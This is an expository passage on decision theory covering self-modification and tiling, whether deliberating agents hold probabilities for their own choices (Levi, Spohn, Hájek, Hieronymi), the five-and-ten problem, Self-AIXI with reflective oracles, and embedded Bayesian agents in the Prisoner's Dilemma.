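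The theorems rule out only a strict preference for self-modification, so an indifferent agent might still modify itself. They also don't show that an agent's trust in itself is deserved. For example, the agent who puts off pressing her button every day doesn't want to change her later selves, because she is sure that one of them will press it.

The theorems also take the prior as given, although an agent that is still working things out may begin with almost arbitrary beliefs. Demski and colleagues want such an agent to act as if it had updated whenever doing so benefits it. Their example is a version of counterfactual mugging in which the agent first sees some practice tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely.

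An updateless agent uses the practice tosses exactly when the predictor does. Suppose that on tails the predictor considers only what the agent would have done after the practice tosses it actually saw. The agent's best policy is then to estimate the bias from those tosses and pay the $10 if the probability of heads is below 10/11. Suppose instead that the predictor averages over everything the agent might have seen, and gives it the $100 with a probability equal to its overall chance of paying. The agent should then always pay, even after a long run of heads, because each time it plans to pay, it gains 1/2 × $100 = $50 on average for a cost of at most $10.

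They would like an agent to treat its own calculations the same way, but don't yet have a theory that makes it do so. One problem is that the agent's observations would have to include its complete state of belief. A statement listing all of a logical inductor's current probabilities would be far longer than any statement it has assigned a probability so far. They describe an unpublished proposal by Sam Eisenstat for extending the inductor's beliefs to such statements, and conjecture that this and a few other conditions would be enough for a more realistic theorem.

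### Later work

In his *Understanding Trust project update*, Demski describes his 2025 follow-up, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. In the first paper, self-modifying acts are a separate class and always work. In the follow-up, the agent believes that any act has some chance of disrupting its own computation. This is closer to ordinary life. The dinner guest accepted a glass of wine knowing that it might affect his judgement, even though he wasn't trying to change himself.

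*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned online manuscript, tries to weaken the assumption that fails for the chess program. It allows the agent's valuation of its unknown later response to fall short by up to ε, and shows that the agent then prefers a self-modifying act by at most ε. For the chess program, ε would be 2. This step is easy to check because the original proof uses Faith in Joint Argmax only once and the other steps don't magnify the error.

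The manuscript then argues that an agent that repeatedly faces the same kind of choice can learn to value its later responses correctly, so that the average shortfall tends to zero. In one version, the agent must keep trying every pair of responses, though less and less often. Under Fine-Grained Fairness, it can learn what a self-modification would be worth without carrying it out, by pretending to modify itself and then giving the response in question.

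These longer arguments need more scrutiny than the first step, and even if they are correct, the guarantee is limited. It doesn't help an agent that faces a choice only once. The average shortfall can also tend to zero while the agent is still occasionally strongly tempted to modify itself. If the shortfall were 1 on rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and 0 otherwise, the average after a million rounds would be only 0.000006. But the agent would have wanted to modify itself six times, and one permanent change could undo the property its designers hoped to preserve.

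Demski is now also studying trust between agents that do update on what they learn. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research training programme MATS, he models human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and asks when one should trust the other. The two may start from different beliefs, so neither can simply treat the other as its later self.

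## An agent that predicts its own choices

A recursive planner has to forecast what she will choose later. In Newcomb Insurance, the equilibria of deliberation also required the agent to have a probability for the choice she was still making. Some philosophers think nobody can sensibly have such a probability. If they are right, it matters how much of recursive planning works without one.

### Betting on one's own act

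Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, held that a decision model should not assign probabilities to the acts the agent is choosing between. One of his reasons is that these probabilities don't affect the choice. The agent considers what each act would lead to and picks the one she likes best, however likely she thought she was to pick it.

His other reason concerns bets. We can normally infer a person's probability for an event from the odds she will accept. But suppose a diner prefers the fish to the steak by $5, and a friend offers her a bet that she will order the steak. She will take the bet and order the steak if she would make more than $5. A $6 profit is equally good to her whether she stakes $1 or $1,000, so we can't infer from her willingness to bet how likely she thought she was to order the steak.

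Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, turns the betting argument into a dilemma. Suppose the friend offers the diner a bet that pays $10 if she orders the fish. She can guarantee the win by ordering it, so she should be willing to pay anything up to $10 for the bet. If her betting rate measures her belief, she is already certain she will order the fish. But Levi holds that someone who is deliberating must regard every option as a serious possibility, so if she is certain she won't order the steak, it is no longer an option. The same argument works for any menu, so an agent's only options would be the best ones, and rules of rational choice would never exclude anything. Levi avoids this by denying that she has a probability for either dish. He allows that she could assign one without contradicting herself, but he calls it a "useless epiphenomenon".

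Levi was answering *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* by Wlodek Rabinowicz, who objected that a diner with any doubt about ordering the fish would refuse to pay $10 for a bet that could never earn her more than $10. Levi replies that taking the bet and ordering the fish is a single option under her control, so she has no room for doubt. This explains why she would pay, but it also weakens the link between betting and belief. The offer gives her control over whether she wins, so the price reflects what she can now bring about, not what she expected before her friend spoke. Levi accepts that his argument depends on equating her betting price with her degree of belief, and an opponent can reject that assumption.

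### How far the ban reaches

If an agent may not have a probability for an act, she may not have one for anything that depends on the act either. Spohn points out that for an act H and an event A whose probability varies with it,

P(H) = [P(A) − P(A | not-H)] / [P(A | H) − P(A | not-H)].

In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full if the agent one-boxes and 1% likely if she two-boxes. If she also thinks it 50% likely to be full, her probability of one-boxing must be (0.5 − 0.01) / (0.99 − 0.01) = 0.5. Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. An agent who follows EDT can avoid the difficulty if she is given the two conditional probabilities, because she needs no others. CDT uses the unconditional probability that the box is full. In the original problem its value doesn't matter, because two-boxing pays $1,000 more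 whatever it is. But in Newcomb Insurance, a follower of CDT who expects to bet "accurate" should one-box only if she thinks it more than 50% likely that the predictor expected her to one-box. Under the ban on assigning probabilities to her own choices, she doesn't have that probability, so CDT gives her no answer.

Forecasts of later choices are safer. When Spohn says that he is very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter, he means that he is unlikely to be in a situation where shorts would be the best choice, such as a day above 20°C or an offer of 1,000 marks to wear them. A recursive planner forecasts her choices in the same way, by predicting the situation she will face and working out what she would do in it. The ban allows this as long as the later choice is not yet up for decision.

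When she chooses a whole policy, however, she decides all her later acts at once. Levi says that the thesis therefore rules out the equivalence of choosing step by step and choosing a whole strategy, presumably because the agent may predict her later acts only when choosing step by step. The hiker reaches the same plan either way, so this difference need not change what an agent does. It matters more for the dinner guest, who may predict that he will drive home if he thinks he will decide at midnight, but not if he thinks he is deciding now. The thesis doesn't determine which of these views he should take in the afternoon.

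### Gaps in what an agent believes

Alan Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) rejects the thesis, partly because an agent with no probabilities for his own choices would also lack probabilities for events that depend on them. Suppose a man is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If the thesis were true, he couldn't have a probability for her worrying while he deliberates. His probabilities for the two trips would also vanish when he began to deliberate and reappear when he finished, although conditionalization never makes a probability vanish. Reflection would fail too, because if he is now 50% confident that he will choose red wine tonight, and knows that he will be deliberating at seven o'clock, he will have no probability at seven for his present one to match. Hájek also finds it odd that onlookers could have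 a probability for the man's choice when the man himself, who knows his own inclinations, could not.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are ordinary, since anyone who takes time to update has them. In their example, Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. She has since found new evidence and is still thinking it through. It would be misleading to say that she is still 75% confident, and no other figure is right yet. Her beliefs about whatever depends on the butler's guilt are also unsettled.

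But Miss Marple is waiting to see where the evidence points, and the man with the holidays isn't. Liu and Price draw on the philosopher Richard Moran to explain the man's case. If you ask someone whether she believes it is raining, she looks at the sky and not into her own mind. If you ask her what she is going to do, she normally considers what would be best to do. Suppose the owner of a guest house asks whether you will have toast this morning, and then whether you expect to order it. While the order is yours to make, the second question is just the first one again. If she asks about tomorrow's toast, you can give a forecast based on your habits.

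On this version of the thesis, a deliberating agent can know what she will do by deciding, and she can keep a record of what she used to expect. But while she is deciding what to do, she can't treat it as a question to be answered from evidence. Liu and Price therefore think that much of the dispute is verbal. Joyce, for example, represents half-formed intentions as probabilities for one's own acts, but agrees with Levi that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is bad reasoning.

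It is bad reasoning, but the agent in Newcomb Insurance instead treats her leaning towards one box as evidence about what the box contains. Moran's point doesn't show what would be wrong with that.

Agents also don't always know themselves better than onlookers do. In *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*, Isaacs and Levinstein describe Jane, who is 50% confident of rain but only 50% sure that this is her level of confidence. Someone offers her a bet that pays $2 if her confidence in rain is anything other than 50%, and costs her $1 if it is 50%. Given her uncertainty about her own confidence, she expects to gain 50 cents on average, but she is bound to lose because her confidence is in fact 50%. Isaacs and Levinstein propose that a decision theory should assess acts conditional on the agent's actual beliefs, desires and options, whether or not she can identify them. Under this proposal, Jane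 should refuse the bet. An agent who predicts her own choices can make the same kind of mistake about the beliefs on which she bases her prediction.

### Certain of a choice not yet made

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, a draft for the Aristotelian Society, argues that a person can be certain what she will choose and still have to choose it. Evidence bears on whether she will do something, and reasons for acting bear on whether to do it. Suppose a woman is considering adopting a child. Her best friend is sure that she will, and she trusts her friend's judgement, so she is sure too. But she doesn't yet see the reasons the way her friend expects her to. She can keep deliberating and stay confident, and each good reason she finds confirms that her friend knows her well.

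Hieronymi thinks the thesis rests on confusing certainty with a lack of influence. If a genetic condition has a 30% chance of becoming fatal and nothing can change that, the outcome is uncertain, but there is nothing to decide. The adoption, by contrast, is certain but still depends on the woman's decision. If this is right, Levi was wrong to say that every option must remain a serious possibility, and a recursive planner may be as certain about her present choice as about her later ones.

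Confidence in a later choice can also be a good reason to start on a plan. Someone may become a whistle-blower because she knows that her resolve will hold. Difficulties arise when an agent expects to choose badly. Professor Procrastinate, for example, has good reason to write a review but knows that he won't. He can decline the invitation or arrange a side bet that makes delay expensive. Hieronymi approves of such planning but regards the need for it as a defect, because Procrastinate is treating his later decision as though someone else would make it.

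Hieronymi also accepts a restriction that ordinary recursive planning lacks. An agent who settles for second best because he can't count on himself should act only on reasons he would accept if he could. Pierre, for example, is bad at keeping secrets and expects to betray his friend's sooner or later. In one version, he reveals it now to impress some people he would like to know. In another, he reveals it now because it would do his friend far more harm later. Recursive planning permits both. Even in the first version, the secret will come out anyway, so the friend is no worse off for an early betrayal and Pierre gains by it. Stephen White, who proposes a similar restriction, objects that Pierre's disloyalty shouldn't entitle him to benefits that a loyal friend would have to forgo. Hieronymi's restriction allows the second betrayal but not the first. The value of a plan therefore isn't enough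 to justify it, since the same plan may be acceptable for one reason and not for another.

### Five dollars or ten

According to Hieronymi, an agent who is certain of her choice need not dwell on the alternative. But she still needs some belief about it, and certainty can remove the usual way of forming one. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take $5 or $10 and is certain that it will take the $5. To find the probability of getting $10 if it takes the $10, it would divide the probability of both by the probability of taking the $10, but each probability is zero, so the result is undefined. The rules of probability therefore let the agent believe anything about taking the $10, including that it would get nothing. If it believes that, it takes the $5, as it was certain it would, and never learns that its belief about the $10 was false.

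The belief can arise even if the agent accepts only what it can prove. Consider a program that knows its own code and knows that it will receive whichever sum it takes. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays more, takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10. Let S be the statement "if the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose that S has a proof short enough for the program to find. The program then takes the $5.
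2. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10. In standard logic, an "if" statement whose condition is false counts as true, so the second half of S is true as well.
4. The program can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that S is true if S is provable.
5. By Löb's theorem, S is provable. The program finds the proof and takes the $5.

Everything the program has proved is true, but it mistakenly used a statement about what it does to predict what would happen if it did something else.

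Levi's requirement would prevent the first version of the problem, because an agent that regards every option as a serious possibility isn't certain it will leave the $10. Spohn's model also prevents it, because the model starts with a probability for each outcome given each act, so the agent never has to divide by the probability of the act. Under CDT, the agent can rely on its belief about how the money is handed out, as long as it didn't derive that belief from a forecast of its own behaviour.

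Engineers might instead make the agent take the $10 at random one time in a thousand. The conditional probability is then well defined, and an agent that knows the rules will expect $10 from taking it. However, doing something by accident can have different results from doing it on purpose. For example, a climber who only ever reaches a certain ledge by slipping will conclude that the ledge is dangerous.

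A recursive planner can have the same problem one step later. If she is certain she will turn down an offer, she may believe anything about how she would behave after accepting it. If she believes she would waste the opportunity, she has a reason to turn it down.

### Self-AIXI

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to simpler ones, and searches its possible actions and observations for the plan with the highest expected reward. In 2023, Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, a variant that predicts its own behaviour instead of searching. It chooses one action at a time and predicts its later actions from a learned model of itself.

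Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, define it with two models. The model ξ predicts each observation and reward e from the history and the latest act, and ζ predicts each of the agent's own acts from the history. After history h, the agent picks the act aₜ with the highest value

V(h, aₜ) = (1/Γₜ) × Σ (γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + …) × ξ(eₜ | h, aₜ) × ζ(aₜ₊₁ | h, aₜ, eₜ) × ξ(eₜ₊₁ | …) × …

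The sum covers every way events might continue. Each r is a reward, each γ is the weight given to rewards at that step, and Γₜ is the total of the remaining weights. The present act has no ζ factor, because the agent is choosing it.

For example, suppose the agent can take 2 units now, or go on to a second step where it can collect 3 units or walk away with nothing. AIXI would go on, because it can see that collecting is best. Self-AIXI needs to know how likely it is to collect. Say it considers two descriptions of itself equally likely. If it is "patient", it goes on 80% of the time and then collects. If it is "impatient", it goes on 20% of the time and then walks away. Ignoring discounting, we can calculate the value of going on in two ways:

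| Treatment of the present act | Chance that it is patient | Value of going on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not evidence about itself | 50% | 1.5 | Take the 2 units |
| Evidence about itself | 80% | 2.4 | Go on |

Wyeth and colleagues' definition uses the second method. They note that an equation in the original proposal leaves out the update on the latest act, and they believe this omission was unintended. With that equation, Self-AIXI would follow a form of CDT for one step, whereas the corrected version follows EDT.

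This evidence concerns only the agent's own later acts. The model ξ treats an act as an input, so choosing it doesn't make the agent more confident that it is in an environment where a predictor expected that choice. If ξ implies that someone filled the boxes before the agent acted, Self-AIXI takes both boxes, as CDT recommends. If the problem is repeated many times, it might still learn to take one box by finding that more money follows.

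Spohn's ban would also prevent the agent in this example from having an opinion about its own character. The agent thinks it is 50% likely to be patient, 80% likely if it goes on and 20% likely if it doesn't. By Spohn's formula, these figures imply that its probability of going on is (0.5 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.5, and the ban rules out a probability for its present act. Spohn could let it start from the 80% directly, but an agent that learns about itself from its behaviour would still need a basis for that figure.

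### Why the agent must be on its own list

Suppose the agent starts only 25% confident that it is patient. Going on would raise this to about 57%, which makes going on worth 1.71 units, so the agent takes the 2 units instead. Patient agents rarely do that, so its confidence falls to about 8%, and it will be even less inclined to go on next time. Neither description fits the agent, because it takes the 2 units but would collect the 3 if it reached the second step, where it would only be comparing 3 with 0.

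An agent that learns by conditionalizing can come to predict a policy only if it initially gave that policy some probability. In 1993, Kalai and Lehrer raised this as a problem for games. Each player's beliefs must contain a "grain of truth", which means they must give some probability to what the others actually do. But the others are choosing best replies to their own beliefs, so the class of policies that everyone considers has to include the best replies to beliefs about that class.

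Small classes of policies can meet this condition. Suppose both players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma consider only policies that cooperate until a certain day, or until someone defects, and defect from then on. A player who is sure that the other will first defect on day 10 does best to defect from day 9, which is also a policy in the class. But this class works for one known game, and a general agent needs a much larger one.

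The class of all computable policies is too small to contain Self-AIXI's own policy. The agent chooses its act using a ζ that combines all the policies in the class, and no program can compute such a combination. Self-reference also causes trouble, because a program can query whether it is more likely to print A or B and then print the less likely one, which makes any definite answer wrong.

Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle, which Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015. A program can ask the oracle whether some program, which may itself consult the oracle, prints a given symbol with probability above p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is higher and no if it is lower, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. When the contrary program asks whether it is more than 50% likely to print A, the oracle answers yes half the time. The program therefore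 prints A exactly half the time, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random. If a program might run forever without printing anything, the oracle divides the missing probability among the symbols.

The new class contains every policy that a program can carry out with random numbers and the oracle, including all the computable ones. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the class contains both a suitable ζ, which gives some weight to every policy in the class, and a Self-AIXI policy based on this ζ. One theorem assumes that a computer can calculate the predictions of ξ to any chosen precision. Another allows the environments to consult the oracle too. The agent may have to randomize. Some reflective oracles are "limit-computable", which means that a computer can approach their answers by revising its guesses, but it has no way to determine how close the current guess is.

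These theorems fill a gap in the original proposal, which assumed that Self-AIXI's policy was in the class it considers. They don't prove that Self-AIXI will eventually behave like AIXI. Catt and colleagues' argument for that also requires the agent to be "reasonable off-policy", a technical condition that, according to Wyeth and colleagues, nobody has shown to hold for any choice of classes. The example of the agent with the 2 units suggests why such a condition is needed. Even if the agent's list included the correct description of itself, its record would fit "would collect" and "would walk away" equally well as long as it never went on.

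Since ζ gives every act some probability, Self-AIXI avoids the division by zero that arises in the five-and-ten problem. But it can still poorly predict what it would do after an act it rarely takes. For games whose rules the players don't know, Wyeth and colleagues use agents that explore more. Such an agent occasionally picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Wyeth and colleagues prove that, for any given margin, the probability that each player is within that margin of a best reply then tends to 1. All the players must share the same oracle, an assumption they find hard to justify for separate agents but more reasonable for one agent's beliefs about itself and its surroundings.

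### When an act is evidence about other agents

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the agent and its environment are independent. Its "embedded Bayesian agents" have hypotheses about a whole universe that includes the agent itself, so the agent's own action can change its beliefs about anything else in that universe.

| Agent | How it arrives at its own later acts | What its present act is evidence about |
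|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Searches for the best ones | Nothing that the act doesn't affect |
| Self-AIXI | Predicts them from a model of itself | Its own later acts |
| Embedded Bayesian agent | Predicts them together with its surroundings | Its own later acts and other agents |

In one Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the agent thinks the other player will cooperate with a fixed probability p, defecting has an expected payoff 1 + p higher than cooperating, so it always defects. An embedded agent may instead give probability s to a universe in which the other player is its copy, and 1 − s to one in which the other player always defects. If its action doesn't change s, the expected payoff is 3s for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it should cooperate when s is above 1/3. Meulemans and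 colleagues say that this reasoning matches EDT and name Spohn's dependency equilibria as one of their inspirations.

They also argue that agents should expect such similarities. Two AI systems may come from the same base model, and two animals may share genes or have found the same solution to a problem. If the agent's prior favours universes with short descriptions, it will favour those with similar agents, because describing one program and saying there are two copies takes less space than describing two different programs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that with such a prior, an agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other. But the theorem doesn't guarantee enough information to matter. In the example, s must be above 1/3, and a prior could satisfy the theorem with a much smaller s.

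Their result about behaviour assumes a grain of truth. They again use reflective oracles to construct a class of hypotheses that satisfies this assumption and includes every computable universe. They prove that embedded agents then get arbitrarily close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is best by its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with other agents' actions. An "embedded equilibrium" is more demanding because the policies must be best given the actual correlations.

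The difference could keep two copies from cooperating. Suppose each starts with s at 0.3. Cooperating then seems to be worth 0.9, so both defect. Each sees the other defect, as both of its hypotheses predicted, so s stays at 0.3 and they go on defecting. Their predictions are all correct, but they never learn that if one had cooperated, the other would have too. As in the five-and-ten problem, the agent keeps its belief about an act because it never performs that act.

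Embedded Bayesian agents update on everything they observe, so they are not updateless planners. Like other agents that follow evidential decision theory, they would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging unless they thought they might be the predictor's simulation.
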